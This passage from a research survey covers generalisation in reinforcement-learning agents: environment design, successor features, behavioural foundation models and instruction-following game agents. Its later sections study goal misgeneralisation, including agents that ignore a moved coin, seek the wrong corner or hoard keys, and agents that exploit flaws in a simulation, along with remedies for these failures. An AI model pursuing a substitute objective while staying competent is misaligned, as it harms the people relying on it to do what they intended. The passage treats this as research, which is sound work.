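In practice, training may never settle into the equilibrium the proof requires, and the regret estimates may be wrong. PAIRED assigns no regret to a solvable level that its antagonist cannot solve. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found in *No Regrets* that the scores used by replay methods tracked the agent's success rate rather than its regret. As a result, agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. *No Regrets* proposes scoring levels by $p(1-p)$ instead, where $p$ is the agent's success rate.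 The score is 0 for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest at $p = 0.5$. It is easy to measure, but it also gives no weight to a solvable level until the agent first solves it.

Accurate estimates of regret do not help when training cannot reduce it. Suppose a corridor forks, with the goal out of sight on one side. A player who knew the level would score 1. An agent seeing it for the first time has to guess, scoring 1 if it is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so it averages 0.7 and no training can remove the regret of 0.3. If an ordinary maze has a regret of 0.2 that training could remove, an algorithm that always picks the level with the highest regret will keep choosing the fork and never train on the maze. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. They propose continuing to reduce regret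 on the other levels while keeping the agent's behaviour on the highest-regret ones fixed.

The guarantee also covers only the levels the generator can produce. If no parameter setting creates a locked door, a policy with the smallest possible worst-case regret may still be unable to use a key.

### From random physics puzzles to designed ones

A generator with few built-in assumptions should leave out fewer cases. Kinetix (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) assembles random two-dimensional machines from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters. The agent controls the motors and thrusters, and its objective in every level is to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. Walking, grasping and some simple video games can all take this form.

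Matthews and colleagues trained one policy on tens of millions of random levels, using the $p(1-p)$ rule to choose among them, and tested it on human-designed levels. It solved some of them zero-shot. Fine-tuning it on a particular level worked much better than training from scratch, and solved some levels where training from scratch failed completely. The objective never changes, so these results are about new bodies and layouts rather than new goals.

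### Player-1 and Script2Play

Many commercial games require similar skills, such as aiming while moving, even though their physics engines and objectives differ. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed sixteen small 2D and 3D environments around such skills. Five involve combat, four driving, four navigation, two aiming, and one moving items around a menu. Each environment's code computes the reward, for example 1 point for each target hit. The appearance, camera, layout and how strongly the controls respond are randomised in each episode.

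Player-1 starts from Qwen3.5, a pre-trained vision-language model, in versions with 9 and 35 billion parameters. The models first learned to copy 16.4 hours of recorded human play from 172 games, then trained in the sixteen environments with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which they completed the task before and after PPO training. GameWorld is a set of 34 browser games.

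| Test | 9B, before | 9B, after | 35B, before | 35B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, combat | 12.5 | 52.3 | 30.3 | 55.6 |
| Minecraft, harvesting | 6.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| GameWorld | 13.1 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 17.3 |

The sixteen environments do not include Minecraft, so the improvement in Minecraft combat is good evidence that training in them transferred to a new game. The improvement in harvesting was much smaller, perhaps because nothing in the environments resembles mining or gathering. In ViZDoom, which is based on the shooter Doom, the 9B model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.69, but its score on the maps that test fighting while moving fell from 0.53 to 0.30.

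Minecraft was not completely new to the models either, since the recordings included it. On a smaller set of Minecraft tasks, the 9B model reached 51.7% with the recordings, while reinforcement learning applied directly to the original model levelled off at 16.7%. Training on more of the environments also helped when the total number of episodes was held constant.

Ouyang and colleagues custom-built their sixteen environments. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent turn a description of a skill into a game, a set of tasks, a program that checks whether a task is complete, and a scripted teacher. The teacher can read hidden information such as enemy positions, but must act through the keyboard and mouse. The trained policy, Script2Play, is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that learns by behaviour cloning from the teacher's successful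 episodes, with only the instruction and the current screen as input.

An automatic audit rejects unsuitable games. The teacher must succeed in at least 95% of test episodes, which shows that the tasks are solvable. Policies that stand still, hold the forward key or press random keys must rarely succeed, which shows that the tasks are not trivial. The teacher must also rarely succeed when given the wrong instruction, such as to shoot the red targets instead of the blue ones, because otherwise a policy could learn to ignore the instructions.

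Script2Play was trained on 150 hours of data from Minecraft and 41 generated Roblox games. Liu and colleagues tested it zero-shot on five games in Unreal Engine 5, an engine absent from its training data. It averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.47, and the best policy trained on human play scored 0.36. This comparison did not include the newest general-purpose models. Liu and colleagues did test three newer ones in Minecraft, where Gemini 4 Argon completed 83% of tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol 74%, Script2Play 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 69%.

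To find out which training games were responsible, Liu and colleagues trained new policies on subsets of the Roblox data. They tested each policy on three of the Unreal games, one for each category of skill.

| Training games | Monster Shoot (combat) | Obstacle Run3D (traversal) | Last Stand (dodging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Traversal | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Dodging | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
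| Combat and dodging | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| None (random play) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Policies scored close to random play in categories they had not trained on. They could use a learned skill in a new engine with different graphics, but practising one skill did little to teach them another. Training on an extra category could even hurt performance. In Last Stand, policies that had also trained on traversal tended to keep moving forward and fell sooner.

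These results also depend on knowing which skills to include. Liu and colleagues chose their mixture by surveying popular games and the tasks in public benchmarks, so they could anticipate the kinds of skill the Unreal games require, even though the games were new to the policy.

### Learned worlds

A world model trained on video could remove the need to write each game in code. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a model that generates an interactive world from a description or an image and responds to the user in real time. Further text prompts can change the weather or add characters while the world runs. For training, the prompt could serve as the parameters $\theta$, with a far wider range than any list of block positions.

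Training agents in worlds generated by Genie 4 is so far mostly a possibility. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists worlds where agents learn new skills among the model's future applications. The page demonstrates an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan for a task and Genie 4 simulates the steps. The model supports about a minute of continuous interaction, objects can change or drift over time, and simulating several independent agents remains difficult. A minute would be enough for Player-1's training episodes, which last at most 50 turns, or about ten seconds of play, but it is only half the length of an XLand episode.

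Earlier work also used learned worlds to test and train agents. Google gave its game-playing agent SIMA goals to reach in worlds generated by Genie 3, according to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Genie 3 was not given the goals and only simulated the results of the agent's actions, so something else had to judge success. Ouyang and colleagues note that SIMA's successor, SIMA 2, has also practised in Genie 3 worlds, with Gemini models providing the rewards. Luo and colleagues cite Dreamer 4, which trained a policy inside a learned environment.

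An agent trained this way may learn to exploit mistakes in the simulation, a problem that Luo and colleagues trace to work from 2018. Choosing levels by regret could make this problem worse. If a block sometimes vanishes when an agent looks away, a second agent that has learned to use this will outscore the first, and the algorithm will select more levels where blocks vanish this way.

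## Giving an agent a new objective

The agent in XLand could play unfamiliar games partly because it received each game's goal as an input. A policy that has learned to collect apples and receives no goal as input will keep collecting them when its user wants wood.

### Goals as an input

A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on both a goal and the current observation. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), each episode begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, and the goal determines the reward. In a maze, the goal might be a pair of coordinates, and the agent would receive a reward of 1 for reaching them.

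An ordinary value function $V(s)$ estimates the return from state $s$ for one objective. A universal value function $V(s,g)$ also takes the goal $g$, so one function covers many objectives. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) used one network to turn the state into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the goal. They estimated the value by taking the dot product of the two lists, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

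This worked when the new goals lay among the training goals. In a small grid world with deadly lava, Schaul and colleagues trained a network with a random half of all positions as goals, and its estimates led to useful behaviour for the other half. They then used a four-room maze with training goals in only three rooms. For goals in the fourth room, the policy scored 24% (± 8), on a scale where random movement scores 0% and the best possible policy scores 100%. The network had received the correct values for its training goals, so poor exploration cannot explain the low score.

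*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) explains that such a network relies on the assumption that a small change in the objective makes a small change in the values. That assumption can fail even for nearby goals, such as two points on either side of a long wall. Far from the training goals, the training data barely constrain the network's output.

### Successor features

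For many objectives, an agent can calculate how the value changes instead of relying on a network to extrapolate. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method.

Let $\phi$ be a list of numbers, called features, that describes what happened in one step. In a gathering game, it could be the number of apples and the number of pieces of wood the agent just picked up. Let $w$ list what each is worth, so that the reward is $r = \phi \cdot w$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. With a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards,

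$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 \cdot w + \gamma\, \phi_2 \cdot w + \gamma^2 \phi_3 \cdot w + \dots\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots\right] \cdot w \\
&= \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.
\end{aligned}
$$

The weights $w$ come out of the expectation because they are the same at every step. What remains, $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected discounted total of each feature. These totals are called the policy's successor features, and they depend on the policy and the environment's dynamics but not on $w$. The agent can learn them by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating each feature as a reward. When the objective changes, the agent can compute the old policy's value under the new $w$ with one dot product and no further training. If the agent isn't given $w$, it can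 estimate it by regressing a sample of rewards on the features.

### Generalised policy improvement

Successor features show how well old policies would do on a new objective. Generalised policy improvement uses those values to build a new policy. Given old policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, the agent takes the action

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w.$$

At every step, the agent chooses the action that would be worth most if one of the old policies took over afterwards. Barreto and colleagues prove that, with exact successor features, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best old policy from every state. It can be better than all of them, because it can follow one policy in the orchard and another in the forest.

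Suppose an agent has learned one policy for gathering apples and another for gathering wood. Without discounting, the first collects 4 apples and no wood per episode, and the second collects 1 apple and 3 pieces of wood. The table shows the total reward each policy would get under different objectives.

| Value of an apple, value of wood | Apple policy (4, 0) | Wood policy (1, 3) | Standing still (0, 0) |
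|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

When wood is worth twice as much as an apple, the wood policy scores 7 and the other policy scores 4, although neither trained on that objective. When the agent loses a point for each item it picks up, both policies score −4. Standing still would score 0, but the agent has no policy for that, and choosing between its two policies at random also gives −4.

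These scores are for an agent that picks one policy for the whole episode. Choosing action by action can sometimes do better. If the agent can wait and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, waiting once and then following the apple policy scores −3.6 instead of −4. The agent would wait, and at the next step it would wait again for the same reason.

That escape works because a single step of the missing behaviour already looks like an improvement. Borsa and colleagues give an example where it does not. A traveller can go straight to the town's best coffee shop, which serves no food, or to its best restaurant, which serves no good coffee. They can also spend some effort searching for a place that serves both. The two old policies are for people who want only coffee or only food, so neither policy ever searches.

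Now the traveller wants both equally, with $w = (0.71, 0.71)$. Going straight to either place gives 0.71. Searching first and then choosing a place with features $(0.71, 0.71)$ gives 1, minus the penalty for searching. But generalised policy improvement cannot find a plan that none of the old policies would carry through. It values the search as if an old policy took over afterwards and went to the coffee shop or the restaurant as usual. That gives 0.71 minus the penalty, so the traveller never searches.

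Barreto and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the new policy can lose compared with the best possible one. If $w_j$ are the objectives of the old policies, $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size the features can have in one step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \epsilon\right).$$

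The guarantee weakens as the new objective gets further from the nearest training objective. With $\gamma = 0.9$, exact estimates and at most one item per step, the agent can lose at most 2 points on an objective 0.1 away from a training objective. For $w = (-1,-1)$, with training objectives $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the limit is about 45, which is too loose to be useful when only 4 points are at stake.

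### Tests of successor features

In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, an agent moved through four rooms containing three kinds of object, and the value of each kind changed 250 times. Their method earned more than twice the average return of an earlier technique for reusing policies, which earned about twice as much as learning each task from scratch. The agent could keep learning during each task, so the comparison measures faster learning more than zero-shot performance. In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. The experimenters had included the distance to all 12 targets among the features, so even the test objectives were easy to express.

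Borsa and colleagues combined successor features with a universal value function. Their network takes a description $z$ of a policy, which is the objective that policy would be best for, and estimates the policy's successor features. The reward for any $w$ can be computed from the features of a recorded step, so the network can learn about policies for objectives the agent has never practised. In the traveller example, the agent soon made nearly optimal choices.

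They also trained agents in a 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Each training task rewarded one kind of object. The zero-shot tests combined these rewards, and some required the agent to avoid a kind of object, although no training task included a negative reward. All the agents did fairly well, and those with successor features did considerably better than those with ordinary universal value functions. At first, recombining the four training policies worked better than using the policy the network produced for the new objective. Training on a wider range of $z$ nearly eliminated that difference.

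All of this requires features that capture what the new objective rewards. If $\phi$ counts only apples and wood, no $w$ can express a preference for fish. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot reproduce exactly, but an agent still has no incentive to catch fish if its features ignore them.

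### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, avoid choosing the features by hand. Their agent first explores without any reward, or learns from recordings of someone else's exploration. For simplicity, suppose rewards depend only on the state.

1. For each policy, consider how much discounted time the agent can expect to spend in every future state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This is the successor measure $M^\pi(s,a,s')$. Multiplying it by the reward in each state and adding up gives $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for any reward at all.
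2. A full table of these times would be enormous, so two networks approximate it. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B(s')$ summarises how to reach a state. Training makes $F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$ match the successor measure of policy $\pi_z$, where $\rho(s')$ is how often $s'$ occurs in the training data.
3. The vector $z$ specifies the policy. In each state, $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$.
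4. When someone supplies a reward $r$, the agent scores a sample of recorded states and averages:

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \rho}\left[r(s')\,B(s')\right].$$

5. Substituting the approximation from step 2 into the calculation in step 1 gives $Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r) \cdot z_r$. The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ therefore always takes the action with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal for $r$.

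To reach a particular state, the agent can use $z = B(\text{target})$. To avoid other states on the way, it subtracts a multiple of their $B$ vectors from $z$.

Touati and Ollivier prove that this method gives the best policy for every bounded reward if the match in step 2 is exact, and that otherwise the loss is proportional to the error. They tested it on mazes, a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pac-Man. It compared well with methods designed for reaching goals, but they give only illustrations for more complicated rewards. The method does not solve exploration, and compressing a reward into a short vector loses information. Any part of the reward unrelated to $B$ counts as zero, and fine local detail is blurred.

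*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that a single representation can give exact values for every reward only if it has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. A continuous environment has infinitely many such combinations. With fewer dimensions, the estimated values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount.

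### Behavioural foundation models

Researchers call an agent of this kind a behavioural foundation model. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines it as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then immediately produce a nearly optimal policy for a broad family of rewards. The definition does not cover environments with new physics or controls.

The best-known example is Meta Motivo, an agent trained to control a simulated human body (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*). Random exploration with such a body rarely produces anything useful, so the researchers added 8,902 motion-capture recordings, about 29 hours of people walking, dancing and doing housework. The recordings contain body positions but no actions or rewards. During training, a second network learns to tell the agent's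 movements from the recorded ones, and the policies receive a bonus for movements it cannot distinguish from the recordings.

A user can give Meta Motivo a reward function, a pose to reach or a motion to imitate, and the model turns each into a vector $z$. The table compares Meta Motivo with separate policies trained for each reward, pose or motion.

| Test | Separate policies | Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters |
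|---|---|---|---|
| 45 rewards, average return | 249.7 | 151.7 | 179.9 |
| 50 poses, share reached | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| 990 held-out motions, share followed to the end | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The smaller model earned 61% of the specialists' reward without training on any of the 45 rewards. It needed about 12 seconds to work out $z$ and act for an episode. A planner with access to the real simulator scored about 18% higher but took at least half an hour.

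Meta Motivo did what people wanted better than its return suggests. Fifty human judges watched clips of the smaller model and the specialists, and rated them successful about equally often on the reward tasks. They considered Meta Motivo's movements more natural in 83% of those tasks and the specialists' in 4%. A reward for moving forward fast doesn't include a term for looking like a person, but training on motion recordings makes the model move more like one. The recordings also limit the model, which struggles with movements unlike those recorded, such as movements on the ground. It senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around a building or pick up a cup.

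### Successors in 2026

Forward-backward (FB) training is partly circular, because $F$ describes a policy that is defined by $F$. Zheng and colleagues found that FB training had not converged to a correct solution after 100,000 updates in a toy environment with three states. Their alternative, one-step FB, learns $F$ and $B$ for the fixed policy that collected the data, then picks the next action that would be best if that policy chose all later actions. One-step FB converged in the toy environment and scored higher than the original in eight of ten benchmark domains, though several of the differences were within the variation between runs.

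One-step FB's largest improvement was for a four-legged robot, where the score rose from 246 to 645. In tasks that involve moving a cube to a target, the score rose only from 2 to 3, while HILP, a method based on distances between states, reached 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward for a single goal state gives One-step FB too little information. The method can also miss a plan that requires several changes to the old behaviour.

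Other work simplifies the training further. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) trains a network only to predict a compressed version of the next state. On its own, this tends to make the compressed states too alike, so the method adds a penalty that keeps them distinct. It is competitive with methods that estimate the successor measure. *ABI* (2026) learns one representation without rewards, then uses it to score short sequences of actions proposed by an existing policy with fixed weights, rather than using a policy that takes the objective as an input.

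### Stating the objective in words

All these methods need a target state, a demonstration or a way to score states, but a goal like "build a shelter near the river" is much easier to describe in words than to score. An instruction-following policy takes the sentence as its goal. It then has difficulty with unfamiliar sentences instead of distant goals.

Pre-training on text makes more instructions familiar to an agent. To a network that starts from scratch, "chop down the tree" and "fell the oak" are unrelated strings of symbols. A network pre-trained on a large body of text already represents them similarly, so practice with the first can help with the second. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the agent of that name, describes how researchers first used pre-trained representations of words, then of sentences, and eventually trained whole vision-language models to act.

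DeepMind's first SIMA agent followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", but was often unreliable when the instructions were new. SIMA 2 starts from a Gemini model and trains on recorded gameplay, mostly by humans, paired with instructions. It can break a broad request into steps, and it comes much closer to human performance than its predecessor. The developers found that mixing in ordinary training data without gameplay was crucial for preserving the model's existing abilities, including reasoning and dialogue.

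An agent may succeed on familiar instructions by memorising whole sentences. To check for this, an experimenter can hold out some combinations of familiar words from training. Training might include "pick up the red key", "pick up the blue ball" and "push the red ball", and the experimenter might test the agent with "push the blue key". The test room should also contain a red key and a blue ball, and picking up the blue key should count as a failure. Otherwise an agent could succeed while ignoring part of the sentence. XLand's held-out games followed a similar design, with goals written in a formal code instead of English. Such a test shows only whether the agent can recombine skills it already has.

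A model can also understand an instruction without being able to carry it out. *SIMA 2* attributes this to pre-training on static text and images, in which a model never acts or experiences the consequences. For example, the Script2Play policies that trained without combat games failed at Monster Shoot, even though the pre-trained model they started from almost certainly had some idea of what shooting a monster means. They probably couldn't aim and fire with a mouse and keyboard.

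The interface can hide this weakness. Luo and colleagues point out that a language model that plans through meaningful commands does not get the same support as a policy that controls the keyboard and mouse. If a script handles the digging, the model only has to decide to mine iron. Success then shows that the model understood the instruction and chose a sensible step, but not that it could do the digging itself.

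Robotics researchers are dividing the work in a similar way. *OMG* (2026) translates language, audio or a person's movements into a motion for a humanoid robot to follow, and leaves physical control to a lower-level system. A controller like Meta Motivo could follow such a motion, but it doesn't perceive objects, so it still couldn't detect whether the cup was in its hand.

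## Agents that keep their skills but pursue the wrong objective

Most agents trained by reinforcement learning learn from rewards, without a description of their objective, and several objectives can fit the same rewards. Suppose the prize in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. An agent that learned to head right would earn the same perfect score as one that learned to head for the prize, and the two would behave differently only if the prize were moved.

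*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a lemma showing that training can produce a capable agent with the wrong objective. Suppose two objectives, $U$ and $\tilde U$, have the same optimal policies on every training level, but on some new level every policy that is optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. An agent that is optimal for $\tilde U$ on every level is then also optimal for $U$ in training, so a method that guarantees only a capable agent with the best training score may produce it. The lemma doesn't show how often this happens.

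### The moved coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay capable but appear to pursue a different reward from the one they were trained on. They call this goal misgeneralisation. They used CoinRun, a platform game earlier used to measure overfitting. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, they put it at a random place the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

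An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, so much of this failure doesn't show up in the score. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with 100,000 training levels, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin by accident, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

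Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it at test time, and moving it more often helped further. If the coin is always in the same place, even thousands of levels with different pits and platforms give the agent no information about whether the coin matters.

The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to head for the end wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times it got there. The estimates of the value function, which guides the policy's training, were instead highest just before the wall, and the coin had no detectable effect on them. So the policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin.

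### Corners, colours and keys

A maze version of the experiment gave a similar result. The agent, a mouse, was trained with cheese always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. Placing the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

In a second maze, the goal was placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its location. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training levels were consistent with both goals.

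In the third environment, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Collecting keys, the substitute objective, was a useful step towards the real one, and it was easier to learn because keys come along more often than rewards.

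Can anyone predict which substitute an agent will learn? Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze. Most of them then trained on a second object. The experimenters put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. They then gave each object a score, with

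$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B))}}.$$

When one object scores one point higher than another, agents should choose it about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some pairs of objects correctly predicted which object agents chose more often in 89.7% of the other pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required that. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, so an agent's current objective is not always enough to predict what it will do.

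Shape mattered more than colour in these mazes, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. But the earlier test used only one pair of objects, and the networks and images also differed, so the results don't yet support a general rule about which feature agents prefer. Brown and Young offer a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, with good accuracy in their toy setting.

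### Lost competence and badly specified rewards

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say this failure occurs when an agent in a new situation still has the capabilities needed for the intended objective, but its behaviour fits some other objective. They count a capability as present if a little further tuning would bring it out.

One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and learned to follow the expert. When the experimenters turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the edge of the arena. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skilfully and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe the negative rewards.

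A badly specified reward is a different problem. If the designer of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, assuming this would lead it to the coin, an agent that ran past a moved coin would get the maximum score, and the fault would lie in the reward. Langosco and colleagues used a correct reward. Their agent scored badly on it in the test levels and would have scored better by taking the coin.

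To tell a wrong objective from lost competence, researchers need to measure whether an agent's behaviour is directed at a goal. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded path: the agent is pursuing some reward, or it is a mechanism following a fixed rule. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the agent earns little of the true reward, they call it goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, one policy walked to the goal's old position, and the calculated probability that it was goal-directed was above 0.999. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

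### Is this just distribution shift?

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that many safety failures are simply incorrect behaviour under distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and use. On this view, it is useful to ask whether good behaviour carries over to the new situation, but there is little need to ask about the agent's true goal, which nobody can observe directly and which may not be well defined. Shah and colleagues agree that goal misgeneralisation is a kind of robustness failure, but consider it worth distinguishing from other kinds.

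Their main reason, which Langosco and colleagues share, is the damage such an agent can do. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a competent one can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. The sphere experiment illustrates this, since the agent scored lower by following the wrong partner than it would have by getting stuck. The moved-coin experiment does not, because missing the coin and falling into a pit both score zero. The argument is about the worst case, since an incompetent agent operating a crane could still do a lot of harm.

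Distinguishing a wrong objective from a loss of skill also affects which remedies make sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is biased, a more accurate world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. Someone who saw the failure only as "poor generalisation" might try to fix it by improving the world model.

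### Choosing levels that separate the objectives

The simplest remedy is to include training levels in which the candidate objectives reward different behaviour. The CoinRun result suggests that a few such levels may be enough, but the designer has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) investigates whether regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return, can be used to find these levels automatically.

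A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the substitute objective performs badly on the true objective. A share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. A policy that pursues the substitute can lose nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is therefore at most $\alpha$.
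2. Real training stops somewhere short of the optimum. If it accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may accept this one.
3. Now train against an adversary that picks the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ with the highest regret. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
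4. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum satisfies

$$\max_{\Lambda} \text{Regret}_{\Lambda}(\pi) \le \varepsilon,$$

and so loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets after training.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. A mouse that always runs to the corner scores 0 whenever the cheese is elsewhere, but it loses only 0.01 on average, which is below $\varepsilon$, so it passes. The adversary would show it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is close to 1.

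The guarantee assumes that training has access to distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in them. Both assumptions may be hard to meet outside a simulator. A designer may well have specified the wrong reward for a situation they never considered.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes: one where cheese usually lay in the corner, one where it usually lay on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They compared domain randomisation with two regret-based methods, prioritised replay and ACCEL. Levels that distinguished the intended objective from the wrong one made up between 0.001% and 10% of the levels supplied.

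With domain randomisation, the agent pursued the wrong objective in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1% was enough, and in CoinRun 2% worked, so the share needed varies between environments. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze at 1%, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL did best when it had the exact regret, avoiding the wrong objective in all three mazes at every share above zero. However, the experimenters calculated the exact regret by having a separate algorithm solve each maze, which isn't possible in most games.

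Without that help, the methods had to rely on the agent's own best return so far, which failed badly with keys and chests. An agent that concentrates on collecting keys rarely gets a high return on a level with few chests, so the level seems to offer little room for improvement. ACCEL then did worse than domain randomisation.

Replay does not help if there are no distinguishing levels. A variant of ACCEL whose edits could create such levels still avoided the problem, but the designer had in effect supplied them through the editing rules.

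### Asking for help

An agent trained only on levels where the coin is by the wall could ask for help when the coin is somewhere else. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. Whenever the agent asked for help, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels where the coin had been moved.

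Five of the rules for asking depended on how unsure the agent was about its next action. All five improved on never asking, but the agent mostly asked once it had reached the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A rule that asked at random moments clearly beat these five. A detector of unusual observations also beat them, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw screen, but it only matched the random rule.

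Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on the test levels themselves, to see how well requests for help could be timed. Both did far better than any of the practical rules. The controller that received the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the first agent's internal features asked more often when there was no coin, 13.4% against 6.1%, and seemed to ask near ledges instead. This is probably because the agent's features don't represent the coin at all, which fits the earlier finding that the coin had no effect on the value function. If so, no rule built on those features can detect that the coin has moved.

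In later work, the same group found that simply checking whether the level had gone on for a while without success worked better than the sophisticated detectors. This check is useful where mistakes do little harm, but less useful if the agent has already done something it can't undo.

### Language-model agents

Shah and colleagues found an early case of this in Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They prompted it with examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknown variables and then worked out a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples were consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask something before you answer".

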